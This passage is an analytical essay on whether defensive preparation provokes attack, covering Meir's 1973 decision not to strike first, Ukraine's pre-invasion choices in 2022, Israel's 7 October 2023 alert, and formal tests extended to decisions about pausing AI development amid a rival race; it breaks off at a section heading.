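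The second decision was whether to strike. Elazar now proposed hitting Syria alone. He said Israel could destroy the Syrian air force by noon and the missile batteries in another 30 hours. If the Syrians attacked at five in the afternoon, Israeli planes could then act freely against their army. He told the meeting this would save many lives. Dayan replied that Israel could not strike even five minutes early unless Egypt opened fire first. Meir set out the political difficulties and postponed the decision, and the State Archives account treats the postponement as a refusal.

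### Why Meir would not strike first

Meir expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support within days. She also remembered that Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had told two successive Israeli ambassadors in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin and Simcha Dinitz, that Israel must never put itself in a position where it could be accused of starting a war. Dinitz recalled the wording as "whatever happens, don't be the one that strikes first." When a minister objected to the decision, Meir told him that fighting for survival also meant keeping Israel's friends, "that is, one friend."

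Meir's own experience also gave her reason not to strike first. As foreign minister after the Sinai campaign of 1956, she had led a diplomatic struggle that ended in Israel's reluctant withdrawal. Tsoref, in *Golda Meir’s Leadership in the Yom Kippur War*, thinks this taught her the danger of starting a war without American consent. Her ministers also believed that the world had tolerated Israel's first strike in 1967 because the country was then small and openly threatened. By 1973 it had wide buffer zones, and the fighting would begin far from its cities.

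In the parts of the 08:05 meeting that CIE translates, no one argued that a strike would provoke a war that Israel might otherwise avoid. War was almost certain either way, and the objection to a strike was almost entirely that Israel might lose American help. The participants had to weigh that risk against the military gain.

### How a promise became a commitment

At 10:15 Meir met Kenneth Keating, the American ambassador. He asked whether Israel would strike first, and she said it would not, although a strike "would make things much easier for us." She asked Washington to pass this on to Cairo and Moscow, along with a warning that Israel knew of the planned attack and would hit back hard.

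The promise was meant to calm Egypt and Syria as well as to keep American goodwill. In a message to Kissinger the day before, Meir had suggested that the two countries might be massing troops because they feared an Israeli attack. If so, this was a security dilemma, and reassurance might have eased it. But Sadat and Assad had set the date for war more than three weeks earlier, for reasons that had little to do with fear of an Israeli attack. The main effect of Israel's reassurance was to let them know that their armies could finish preparing undisturbed.

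Kissinger was in New York, where an aide woke him with Keating's report at about 6 a.m. (noon in Israel). He called the Soviet ambassador and then Mordechai Shalev, then Israel's senior diplomat in Washington, and told Shalev that "there must be no preemptive strike." About 45 minutes after his first call, he phoned Shalev again. By then Keating's full report had arrived, and Kissinger had told the Soviets and the Egyptians that Israel would not attack. He told Shalev that "we have hereby undertaken a commitment" that Israel would not initiate any action, so a strike after that would have broken his promise as well as Meir's.

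On 23 October, Kissinger told his senior staff that it was "total nonsense" to say the United States had prevented an Israeli strike. Shalom, in *US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger on the Yom Kippur War*, uses the documents to dispute this denial, and Burr also concludes, correctly, that Kissinger advised against preemption. But his warning of 6 October came after Meir had given Keating her promise, so it cannot explain what she decided at 08:05. His earlier advice can, because it had long since created the expectation that Israel would not strike first. On 6 October he was mostly holding Israel to a decision it had already made.

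The full cabinet met at noon. Several ministers had known nothing of the danger, and Dayan told them to expect war at 18:00. Meir admitted that she had been "very drawn" to a strike but said that Israel must not appear to be the aggressor. The justice minister, Yaakov Shimshon Shapira, later protested that she had promised the Americans not to strike first without consulting the government. The next day Meir said that they had all decided together, but the ministers had only gone along with a promise she had already made.

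A siren sounded at about 14:00, while they were discussing what to do about Syria if only Egypt opened fire. Both countries had attacked, four hours earlier than Marwan had said. Egypt claimed that it was responding to an Israeli naval attack in the Gulf of Suez, so Israel was accused of starting the war despite its restraint.

### Why Israel did not mobilize earlier

It is fair to say that in the last hours Israel knew the attack was coming and refused to strike first to please Washington. This common account does not explain well why the government called up no reserves in the days before, even though the regular army went on high alert.

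The standard explanation comes from the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry headed by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court. It heard 90 witnesses and published its first findings in April 1974. The commission blamed what it called the "conception", a fixed belief in military intelligence that Egypt would not go to war until it could attack deep inside Israel from the air, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Analysts explained away the troops massing at the front as an exercise. The commission also found no basis for relying on Zeira's promise to give enough warning for a call-up.

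The commission held Elazar, Zeira and Shmuel Gonen, the commander of the southern front, responsible. It commended Meir's conduct and cleared Dayan, and it deliberately left aside the responsibility of ministers. The public was furious, and Meir and Dayan eventually resigned. The commission's verdict on the intelligence may still be correct, but an inquiry that avoided judging ministers was poorly suited to finding political reasons for their inaction.

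Kipnis thinks those political reasons were decisive. In his account, Meir had promised Kissinger well before October that Israel would let the other side start the war, which ruled out both a first strike and a comprehensive mobilization. Meir and Dayan also wanted to keep military tension out of sight. Earlier in 1973, Kissinger had proposed negotiations based on Egyptian sovereignty over Sinai, with Israeli forces staying at key points for years. Meir had rejected the proposal and feared that a visible war scare would give Kissinger a reason to press it on her. Kipnis quotes Elazar as saying in May 1973 that Israel did not want to "inflate preparations" in a way that would advance Egypt's political aims without a war.

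Elazar's remark is good evidence that politics affected how openly the army prepared, but weaker evidence that it stopped a call-up in October. Kipnis himself reports that three days before the war, Meir fully accepted Dayan's argument that Egypt would now prefer another round of diplomacy to fighting. Her theory was political, while Zeira's was about air power, but it still led her to disbelieve the warnings. Once she believed them, she approved a large call-up within about four hours, which is hard to explain if a promise to Kissinger had forbidden one. Shalom also reports that the historians Hagai Tsoref and Meir Boimfeld reject the claim that Israel had a prior understanding with Washington on preemption.

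Dayan gave the commission another reason. He had thought that the regular army and the air force could hold either front without reserves, and he presented an intelligence report from five months earlier that reached the same conclusion. Someone that confident could expect a war and still not call up the reservists, especially since mobilizing them was expensive. *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, notes that Israel could not keep its 200,000 reservists in the field for long without wrecking its economy. Elazar had also lost credibility because of the false alarm in May.

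The best explanation for Israel's failure to call up its reserves in the days before 6 October is therefore that its leaders did not believe war was coming. Kipnis shows, though, why it suited Meir to think war unlikely: she then did not have to choose between calling up the reserves and holding off Kissinger's plan.

Some of the failure had nothing to do with Washington. A standing plan for the regular army called for two armored formations near the canal and a third behind them. Moving them there would have broken no promise and done no diplomatic harm, yet the tanks were not in position when the attack came, hours after the warning. Gonen testified that he and Elazar had held off because the move might alert the Egyptians and lead them to change their plans. Elazar, however, testified that Gonen had assured him at noon that the forces would deploy as planned.

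### What a strike could have achieved

Elazar's estimate of what the air force could do to Syria was probably the best available that morning, but it assumed more time than he had. Meir would have had to approve the strike before Marwan's timetable had been tested, and the planes would have reached Syria around noon or a little later. The Syrian army attacked about two hours after that, when the air force would still have had to deal with the missile batteries. These protected the Syrian ground forces and were the main obstacle to the planned Israeli air support on the Golan.

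Later fighting suggests that the missiles would have been a serious problem. Egypt and Syria had large numbers of the mobile Soviet SA-6, and even the United States had no effective countermeasure to it. When Israeli planes attacked Egyptian airfields and ground forces on 7 October, they suffered heavy losses and did little damage. Egypt had put its aircraft in concrete shelters after losing most of its air force on the ground in 1967. On 9 October, Dayan listed assumptions that had proved wrong, including the idea that air attacks could put Syria out of the war in half a day.

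Kissinger said later in the war that a preemptive strike "would not have changed the outcome in any sense," but he had advised against one and so had a motive to believe this. Dayan, who had also opposed the strike, made a weaker claim on 7 October, when he doubted that it would have changed the situation drastically. Still, an attack on Syria alone could hardly have stopped the Egyptians from crossing the canal. At most, it might have helped the Golan front during the first day or two, when 177 Israeli tanks faced about 1,400 Syrian ones. It might have saved some of the Israeli soldiers who died there, which would have been reason enough to strike if there had been no reasons against it.

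An earlier call-up would probably have been worth more than a strike on 6 October. On the Golan, the army stopped the Syrian advance only when the reserves arrived. It had too few transporters to move all its tanks in half a day, so many drove to the front on their own tracks and wore them out. One more day would have eased both problems, and a call-up on 5 October would have been much less likely to lose American support than a strike the next day.

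### What American help depended on

Israel's restraint did help establish who had started the war. On the morning of 6 October, the US defense secretary, James Schlesinger, told a crisis meeting that if Israel had not started it, "it's the first time in 20 years." He wondered whether Israeli reports of an attack were a cover story, but by evening he knew they were not. If Israel had struck at noon, his suspicion would have been correct, and Meir would have had only Marwan's word as evidence that an attack was coming anyway.

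The clearest benefit was diplomatic. Israel did not want the UN Security Council to call a ceasefire while Arab troops held ground they had just taken. On the first day of the war, Kissinger assured the Israeli foreign minister, Abba Eban, that Washington would not hurry to the Council. He also favored a ceasefire that returned both sides to their prewar lines. Such terms penalize whoever attacked first, so he would have found them much harder to defend if Israel had struck first.

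American weapons came more slowly. In the first days of the war, American officials expected Israel to win quickly without them. Schlesinger warned that unnecessary aid would ruin the American claim to be an honest broker, and Kissinger wanted any deliveries hidden from the Arab states. Israel's airline, El Al, sent planes with their markings painted over to collect missiles from a US naval base, but a television crew filmed one of them.

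On 9 October, Dinitz told Kissinger that Israel had lost 49 planes and about 500 tanks. Nixon promised that the United States would replace the losses. The administration then spent several days trying to charter civilian aircraft, but the airlines refused to fly arms into a war zone. By 12 October, according to the Israel State Archives' *The Families and Soldiers are Waiting for the Magic Word*, people in Meir's bureau were near despair and suspected the Pentagon of sabotage. The military airlift was under way by 14 October, and by the next day 18 Phantom fighters and 14 transport planes had reached Israel.

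It is uncertain how much harm the delay did. Elazar said on 12 October that the air force was close to having too few planes for its missions. Tsoref cites the historian David Tal, who thinks Israel was not short of weapons in the near term and was asking for what it would need in a longer war. The Pentagon history says that Dinitz exaggerated the ammunition shortage to make Kissinger move faster, though the need for combat planes was real.

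Washington's stated reasons for the airlift had little to do with who had fired first. The Soviet Union had begun flying large quantities of arms to Egypt and Syria, and attempts at a ceasefire had failed. Kissinger told his staff that if a Soviet-armed country defeated another American ally, other governments would conclude that they should rely on Moscow. That argument would also have applied if Israel had struck first. Nixon's view that the Israelis "must not be allowed to lose" was also unconditional.

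The United States would therefore probably have sent some help even after an Israeli strike. But Schlesinger and others were already reluctant to arm Israel when it was plainly the victim, and a strike would have given them a much better argument. It is easy to imagine a delay of two weeks instead of one, though no document can show it. Meir was right that striking first would have made American help harder to get, but she could not know how much harder, and historians still do not know.

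Israeli leaders acted as if Washington owed them something for their restraint. Early on 7 October, the deputy prime minister, Yigal Allon, sent Kissinger a summary of the fighting and reminded him that Israel had not struck first, for political reasons Kissinger knew. Meir told her ministers that they made this point at every opportunity.

### Meir's doubts

On 7 October, with Syrian units nearing the Jordan River bridges and Egyptian troops across the canal, Meir said that if Israel was ever in that position again, it should ignore the world and let the army strike first. She complained that only the Americans thought well of Israel for its restraint, and that even Kissinger could not find two or three other countries to demand that the attackers return to their lines. According to Tsoref, this was the only time in the war that she expressed remorse over the decision not to strike first.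 The bureau journal suggests that she was tormented by doubt for several days but did not show it.

Her doubts are better evidence of the strain of that week than of whether she had been wrong, because on 7 October Israel had already suffered the military consequences of her decision and most of the American help had yet to arrive. By 1 November, she was defending the decision to Nixon in person. She told him that Israel had taken "a terrible risk" so that its friends would know exactly how the war had begun. She also said that she had overruled her chief of staff and her defense minister, Dayan, although the minutes show that Dayan argued against a strike.

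## Does preparing provoke an attack? Inquiries, war counts and experiments

Stalin kept Soviet troops out of their firing positions in June 1941 to avoid provoking Hitler, but Germany attacked anyway. One case cannot show how often such a fear is justified. Leaders and commanders have since held back for similar reasons in Ukraine in early 2022 and in Israel on the night before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Political scientists have studied the risk of provocation more directly, by counting the wars that began out of fear of attack and by using surveys to test how people react to threats.

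### Ukraine: disbelief and the fear of panic

Russia assembled as many as 190,000 troops around Ukraine before it invaded on 24 February 2022, according to Gurantz's *Pretexts for War and the Preinvasion Crisis in Ukraine* (2024), a study for the US Army War College. In January the CIA director, William Burns, told the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that the Russians would seize the cargo airport at Hostomel, outside Kyiv, and fly in troops to take the capital. Zelensky thought the prediction was exaggerated and asked Burns to stop talking openly about an attack because the talk was hurting the economy. The account of this exchange comes from Korotunenko's *The day before the war*, a reconstruction based on three books by Western journalists.

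Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, wanted to mobilize faster. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) write in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* that "political barriers" held him back. In a televised address on 22 February, two days before the invasion, Zelensky called up reservists but said he was not ordering a general mobilization, according to the news report *Ukraine Broadens State Of Emergency, Calls Up Military Reservists*.

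Part of the explanation is that Zelensky and his closest advisers did not think an invasion would be rational. One intelligence adviser thought until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. Earlier alarms had also passed without an invasion. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then sent many of them home, though they left their heavy weapons behind. American officials thought an invasion likely on 20 January 2022, and President Joe Biden told allies it might come on 16 February. Each date that passed made the next easier to dismiss, as with the dates that Soviet agents supplied in 1941.

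Zelensky also had little to gain by agreeing with the Americans in public, since doing so would have frightened Ukrainians without bringing the help he wanted most. On 19 February, in Munich, US vice president Kamala Harris told him that an attack was days away at most and advised him to mobilize more troops. He asked whether admitting the threat would bring sanctions on Russia, closed ports, missiles or fighter jets. In Korotunenko's account, the answer was that nobody could punish Russia for a crime it had not yet committed.

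Zelensky gave his main defense of the decision six months later, in Khurshudyan's *An interview with Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky*. He said that if the government had told people the previous October to put money aside and store food, Ukraine would have lost $7 billion a month, and Russia would then have conquered it in three days. In his view, people flee during chaos, and those who stayed stopped the invasion.

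The $7 billion is probably too high. In the same interview, Zelensky gave $5 billion to $7 billion as the monthly loss after the full-scale invasion began, when Russia was shelling cities and the government had to pay a much larger army. He then applied the top of that range to months in which Ukraine would have had a warning but no invasion. Some of the damage also happened without a warning from Kyiv. Zelensky said Ukrainians had been withdrawing money throughout December, January and February because the American warnings were public, so the extra cost of a Ukrainian warning was only what it would have added to those losses.

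The claim that Russia would have won in three days is harder to test. An early exodus might have weakened the country, and a government that loses tax revenue before a war has less to fight with. But Zelensky's argument is mostly about what to tell civilians. It does not explain why so few troops were stationed north of Kyiv, since he could have sent more there without telling anyone to store food.

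Many Ukrainians rejected Zelensky's defense, and Stars and Stripes (2022) called the wave of public criticism after the interview unprecedented since the war began. People described what they would have done differently had they known, and some public figures held him partly responsible for the atrocities that followed. Their complaint was that civilians who stayed in the path of the invasion had no chance to weigh the risk for themselves, a loss that his figures leave out.

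### Preparing in secret

Zaluzhnyi prepared anyway and hid much of what he was doing. On 8 February the army began an exercise called "Snowstorm 2022", which served as cover for moving troops and disguising aircraft, tanks and anti-aircraft systems. When Zelensky visited the exercise on 16 February, Zaluzhnyi showed him the Western weapons but did not tell him how he planned to respond to an invasion. He also gave a false plan to General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

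He feared leaks with good reason, because Russia had agents inside Ukraine's security service, and some of the service's officers defected early in the invasion. But Korotunenko writes that he also feared that Ukrainian society and Zelensky himself would learn of his strategy. That suggests he expected the president to object, though all of this depends on what people told journalists after the two men fell out.

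In the last days before the invasion, Ukraine's army secretly moved its air defenses and warplanes, and most of them survived the first bombardment. This seems to have been the most valuable step it took, and one of the least visible. Gustafson and colleagues write that Russia's failure to destroy the air defenses and warplanes also doomed its air assault on Hostomel, where it lost many of its professional airborne troops. Stalin's air force, by contrast, lost much of its strength on the ground because he allowed it to disperse only on the last night.

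Ukraine prepared secretly but planned for the wrong attack. Ukrainian intelligence expected the main attack in the eastern region of Donbas and took the Russian build-up north of Kyiv for a diversion. Many units from the Hostomel area had gone east, and 45,000 of the about 110,000 soldiers Ukraine had gathered were on the eastern front line. When the invasion began, Russian troops outnumbered the defenders in the north by 12 to 1. More reservists would have helped there only if the general staff had also believed that Kyiv was the target.

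### Provocation and pretext

Ukraine also worried about giving Russia an excuse. In the last week before the invasion, shelling and gunfire from Russian-backed separatists rose sharply. Zelensky ordered soldiers to show restraint, and troops at the front had instructions not to return fire, according to Hinnant, Chernov and colleagues (2022), in *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings*. American officials had asked for this restraint. Some of them also hesitated to send weapons to Ukraine or troops to Eastern Europe for fear of supplying a pretext, and some worried that detailed intelligence would let Ukraine strike first.

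The documented fear of provocation was about shooting and Western weapons. Zelensky's stated reason for not alarming the country was economic, so it would be a mistake to count his reluctance to mobilize as another case of fearing provocation.

A pretext is also different from a provocation. Gurantz draws on the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, who argued that in some crises one side has already decided on war and only wants a way to justify it. Restraint by the victim cannot stop such an attack and can only affect who gets the blame. A victim that gives the attacker a pretext may therefore lose support afterward, which is the danger described for Israel in 1973.

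An attacker who needs a pretext can also create one. Before invading Poland in 1939, Nazi troops seized a German radio station, broadcast a message in Polish and left behind the body of a prisoner in Polish uniform to make it look like a Polish attack. In 1914 Austria-Hungary sent Serbia ten demands that it expected Serbia to refuse, and declared war even though Serbia accepted nine. In February 2022 separatists released a video of a car bomb as evidence of Ukrainian aggression, but the file's metadata showed that it was recorded three days earlier.

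Gurantz thinks that restraint, continued diplomacy and the publication of intelligence together denied Putin a believable excuse. His best evidence is that even prominent critics of American aid, such as the political scientist John Mearsheimer, accept that Putin started the war. But he concedes that the invasion might have produced this reaction on its own. An attack on a foreign capital is hard to present as self-defense, whatever the defender did the week before. Some exchanges of fire in Donbas would probably have changed few minds in Europe, although nobody in Kyiv could be sure of that at the time.

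The restraint was also dangerous. The United States approved an extra $200 million in military aid in late December, before the invasion, and sent almost $4 billion in the first three months after it. Gurantz notes that critics would have blamed Washington for holding back if Ukraine's army had collapsed. Losing the battle for Kyiv would have been enough to make the policy look like a disaster.

### Israel: readiness without visible moves

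Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza at about 6:30 a.m. on 7 October 2023. During the evening and night before, Israeli military intelligence and the army's Southern Command received five warning signs, including the activation of dozens of SIM cards in Gaza and suspicious movements around Hamas's rockets. According to Ynetnews' summary, *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, the army's inquiry found that officers had a plausible explanation for each sign, mainly that similar things had happened before.

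The head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, held a call at about 3 a.m. to assess the situation. Half an hour later he told senior officers that a surprise raid was possible. But the main instruction was to raise readiness without moving tanks or scrambling aircraft, so as not to provoke a response. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, took the same approach later that night. These details come from Israel National News, which relays a television report on a revised internal investigation. The army had rejected the first version, so the exact sequence may change.

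A second reason for keeping still was that Hamas watched Israeli movements and might have learned from a sudden alert that Israel had detected its activity, and how. Officers therefore did not pass the warning signs on to soldiers and field commanders. At 4:30 a.m. the head of the Operations Directorate, Oded Basyuk, issued a summary that again stressed the protection of intelligence sources.

Protecting a source is a separate reason not to act from fear of provocation. Exposing the source does not make the attack more likely, but it may leave the country without warning of the next one. That loss is serious if tonight's alarm is false, but trivial if thousands of gunmen are about to cross the border. A commander who gives great weight to protecting the source therefore usually doubts the warning.

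The fear of provoking Hamas depended on a similar judgement. Hamas was preparing an invasion, but Israeli officers attributed its activity partly to anxiety about Israel's own intentions. Details leaked from a cabinet meeting the previous week had suggested that Israel was considering assassinating Hamas leaders in Gaza. If Hamas had only been bracing for an Israeli attack, Israel would have faced a real security dilemma, because moving tanks toward the fence could have confirmed Hamas's fears and started a fight that neither side had planned. Since Hamas already intended to attack, Israel's inaction only allowed it to proceed with its plan.

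In practice, readiness without visible moves involved very little preparation. Finkelman asked for a higher alert in the air defenses and another battery of Iron Dome, the rocket interception system, but the air force did not carry out the request. Officers decided to transfer attack helicopters to a base in the south, then reversed the decision. No one briefed the air force commander. The 671 soldiers stationed with the Gaza Division over the holiday stayed at their ordinary alert level, and 157 of them died in the fighting.

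The inquiry concluded that the army could have improved its readiness without exposing its sources. This is persuasive, because officers could have woken the soldiers, issued ammunition and told them what to watch for without being seen from Gaza. The inquiry also found that nobody had declared the situation urgent that night, and it blamed a "rigid mindset". Disbelief therefore explains the failure to act better than fear of provocation does, since officers who expected an invasion at dawn would have been unlikely to leave their soldiers asleep for fear of how Hamas would react.

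Zaluzhnyi's concealed preparations achieved far more than Israel's, largely because he had two weeks and had concluded that war was coming. The Israeli officers had a few hours and mostly expected to deal with the matter the next day.

### Counting the wars that began out of fear

Cases like these come to historians' attention because an attack followed. They show nothing about alerts that passed without a war, or about how often alarm alone makes a country attack. Dan Reiter tried to measure how often alarm leads to war in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995). He examined 67 interstate wars that began from 1816 to 1980 to find which were preemptive, meaning that the attacker went to war mainly because it expected to be attacked soon.

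He found three, or about 4 percent: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Most attackers struck to gain something, such as territory or a change of government, not because they thought they were about to be attacked.

The three cases differ in how far a defensive step was to blame. China intervened in Korea as American-led forces advanced toward its border. That advance was offensive, even if Washington did not mean to cross into China. In 1914 Russia's general mobilization helped bring on Germany's declaration of war. In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into Sinai after a false Soviet report that Israel was massing troops against Syria. Egypt then expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. The move into Sinai was at least partly precautionary, and Israel attacked within three weeks. Preparing can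 therefore provoke an attack, though arguably only two wars in 165 years fit this pattern well, and 1967 is a doubtful example because Egypt also closed the straits.

Reiter's count also leaves out preventive wars, which preparation might provoke if an enemy sees its target arming and strikes before it is ready. Counts that include them are much higher. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Lebow classes just under a fifth of the motives for the post-1648 wars he studied as security, a category broad enough to include preventive wars. The figures are not strictly comparable, since Lebow counted motives and covered a longer period. A long rearmament program is also more likely to provoke a preventive war than a week's alert, because an alert changes the balance of forces much less.

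Preemptive wars may also be rare because leaders who expect an attack hold back. Meir refused to strike first in 1973, so that war counts as an Arab attack rather than a preemptive war. Gurantz notes that states have sometimes decided against striking first, or delayed a war, because they lacked a justification. Even Hitler told his navy in 1941 to avoid fighting American warships so that Roosevelt would have no excuse to enter the war.

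This restraint could explain Reiter's low count of preemptive wars in two ways, which his figures cannot distinguish. Governments that dread being seen as the aggressor may hold back from attacking even when a rival's mobilization alarms them, in which case the low count reflects a real safeguard. But governments may also avoid alarming steps whenever a rival seems nervous, in which case the most dangerous mobilizations never happen and the count understates the risk of ordering one.

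Three in 67 is the share of wars that were preemptive, but a leader deciding whether to mobilize needs to know what share of alarming steps led to an attack that would not otherwise have come. Three wars would be a terrible record if states took 10 such steps in those years, but the danger would be slight if they took 1,000. They certainly took far more than 10, since most crises involve alerts or troop movements and end without war, but that isn't enough to calculate a rate.

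### What experiments add

Experiments can compare people who face a provocative act with similar people who do not, which history rarely allows. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2021) use "provocation" to mean an increase in a target's resolve in response to threats or force. Targets often seem to respond this way, even though threats and force raise the expected cost of a dispute and so should make them more willing to give way.

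People who read that a rival has attacked may also conclude that the rival is more hostile or that the disputed territory is more valuable, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore designed survey experiments to rule out such inferences. In one design, the crucial event in the story depended on chance, so it revealed nothing about the rival's plans. They found strong evidence that threats and attacks can increase resolve, but only suggestive evidence that this happens because people care about reputation and honor.

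The finding makes it harder to dismiss the fear of provocation as an excuse, but it applies only loosely to the decisions in Moscow, Kyiv and southern Israel. The experiments tested reactions to threats and attacks, while dispersing aircraft or waking a garrison threatens nobody directly. A person who gets angry when a rival kills a pilot may not be angry when the rival calls up reservists. The respondents were also members of the public, and greater support for standing firm is a much weaker response than ordering an invasion.

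The results probably apply better to the rule against returning fire in Donbas, because killing Russian soldiers could have stirred Russian public opinion in a way that putting Ukrainian reservists in trenches would not. They might also apply to a mobilization that a government announces with threats, which is one reason to keep the announcement low-key.

Cho, Haynes and Yoder (2024) explain why a step that provokes an opponent can also be a more credible signal. A government that would give in under pressure has good reason to avoid raising the risk of war, so when a government takes such a step anyway, its opponent has grounds to think it will fight. A harmless gesture gives no such assurance, because a bluffing government can make it just as easily.

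This matters for Ukraine because Putin seems to have expected little resistance. Russian planning assumed that Ukraine would not fight, as in 2014, and some Russian soldiers packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. General mobilization in January would have been evidence against that assumption, and it might have made Putin reconsider, enlarge his force or attack sooner. Zaluzhnyi's hidden preparations could have none of these effects because Putin did not know about them. Zelensky's public calm may even have supported the Russian view that the country was unready. Mobilization probably had little chance of deterring Putin, because he held that view firmly and his advisers seldom contradicted him, but anyone who counts the risk of provoking him should also count that chance.

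### How likely a defensive step is to bring on an attack

This evidence suggests that a purely defensive step seldom causes a war that would not otherwise have happened, though none of it gives a percentage. The clearest exception is still 1914, when Germany, like Israel in 1967, expected a large advantage from striking first. An alert is most dangerous when the other side has not yet decided on war, can attack quickly, and expects to lose a great deal by waiting.

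Gurantz suggests that deployments look defensive when they follow the enemy's and are proportionate to them. By that standard, a Ukrainian call-up in February 2022, when 190,000 Russian troops were at the border, would have looked about as defensive as a mobilization can.

The strength of the warning also limits how much provocation can matter. Let $p$ and $q$ again be the chances of attack without and with action, and suppose that readiness cuts the losses from an attack by a fraction $r$. Ignoring other costs, acting reduces expected losses if $q(1-r) < p$, or

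$$r > 1 - \frac{p}{q}.$$

If the chance of attack is 90 percent, readiness is worthwhile when it prevents more than a tenth of the losses, even if it makes the attack certain. Anyone who believed the warnings was in roughly this position in Moscow on the last evening of peace and in Kyiv during the final week.

Provocation could matter much more when the warning is weak. If the chance of attack were 20 percent, a step that made war certain would have to prevent over 80 percent of the losses to be worth taking, and few defensive measures can do that. But the historical record gives little reason to expect preparation to raise the risk that much. If the same step raised the chance from 20 to 25 percent, it would have to prevent only over 20 percent of the losses.

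## Formal models: when a rival makes it rational to carry on

A leader who fears provocation usually thinks that war may not be coming and that an alert could cause it. Comparing the overall chance of attack with and without preparation obscures this worry, because it combines attacks that were coming anyway with attacks that the preparation causes. Separating the two gives a test that a leader could apply with rough numbers. A similar test works for the fear that pausing AI development would give a rival the lead, but the rival's choices matter more in that case, and most formal work on AI races is about them.

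### A test for provocation

Let $p$ be the chance of attack if the leader does nothing, and $s$ the share of the loss that preparing would save. Let $q$ now stand only for the chance that preparing triggers an attack that would not otherwise come. Set the loss from an attack on an unprepared country at 1, so that doing nothing has an expected loss of $p$. If the leader prepares, an attack was coming anyway with probability $p$, or the preparations set one off with probability $(1-p)q$. The loss is $1-s$ in both cases. Ignoring other costs and any deterrent effect, the leader should prepare if

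$$p > (1-s)\,[\,p + (1-p)q\,],$$

which simplifies to

$$ps > (1-p)(1-s)q.$$

The left side is the loss that preparing prevents when an attack was coming anyway, and the right side is the damage that preparing does when no attack was coming.

Suppose the chance of attack is 30 percent and preparing would halve the losses. The leader should prepare unless the alert would turn more than about 43 percent of otherwise peaceful outcomes into wars ($q > 0.43$). If the chance of attack is 60 percent, the left side is 0.30 and the right side cannot exceed 0.20, so the leader should prepare even if doing so is certain to provoke an attack. In general, fear of provocation cannot justify inaction once $p$ and $s$ add up to more than 1.

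If the chance of attack is only 5 percent and preparing still halves the losses, the limit on $q$ is also about 5 percent. A leader in this position has more reason to prefer quiet steps, such as Ukraine's hidden dispersal of its warplanes, because they lower $q$.

### A test for rival advantage

For an AI pause, let $r$ be the risk of catastrophe if a developer continues and $r'$ the risk after a pause. The pause also adds a chance $d$ that the rival takes the lead. If that happens, the risk of catastrophe is $r_v$, and the rival's victory does some further harm $V$, for example by leaving the loser at its mercy. With $L$ as the loss in a catastrophe, the developer should pause if

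$$rL > d(r_vL + V) + (1-d)r'L.$$

Provided that the rival's lead would be worse than a pause that works, this gives an upper limit on $d$:

$$d < \frac{r-r'}{(r_v-r') + V/L}.$$

All the numbers below are illustrative, and none is an estimate.

| Risk if one continues ($r$) | Risk after a pause ($r'$) | Risk if the rival leads ($r_v$) | Further harm ($V$) | Pause if $d$ is below about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
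| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | $0.5L$ | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | $0.1L$ | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | $0.5L$ | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | $0.5L$ | 0.02 |

Two people who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about pausing because they disagree about how bad a rival's victory would be. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be half as bad as a catastrophe should reject a pause that adds a 10 percent chance of losing the lead, while someone who thinks it would be a tenth as bad should accept it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Tolerating that risk would be consistent with this test if they set $V$ high enough.

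The rival's carelessness matters less in this example. If the rival were only as dangerous as the developer ($r_v = 0.10$), the limit in the top row would rise from 8 to 9 percent.

The bottom row shows the case where the pause achieves little. A developer that stops for six months and then resumes with the same methods loses part of its lead and gains almost nothing. A supporter of a pause therefore has to explain what work it would allow, as well as how serious the warning is.

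Estimates of the United States' lead over China are relevant to $d$ but cannot determine it. The test treats $d$ as fixed, but the rival also decides whether to slow down, and its decision may depend on what it sees the developer do.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who oppose slowing down AI development often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces this thought experiment to work at RAND in the 1950s. The police hold two partners in crime, and each can betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

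In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either one alone can catch only a hare. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other does, but neither wants to hunt it alone. The table ranks the outcomes for one side in each game, with 4 as the best.

| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
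| It pauses and the rival races | 1 | 1 |

The games differ only in whether a side would still race if it knew that its rival had stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma it would, so proof that the rival has stopped would not persuade it to stop, and an agreement needs penalties that reduce what each side gains by racing. In the stag hunt, reliable proof is enough, because each side would stop if it knew the other had. If the ranks in the table are treated as payoff amounts, pausing in the stag hunt has the higher expected payoff whenever the rival is more likely than not to pause.

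Both games can end in a race, so a race between companies or countries does not show which game they are in. The statement "if we stop, they won't" is also compatible with both. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favor a pause if every competitor joined. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), takes this to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did the same, which is the stag hunt. But such statements do not bind the firms, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to make one.

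### How bad the catastrophe has to be

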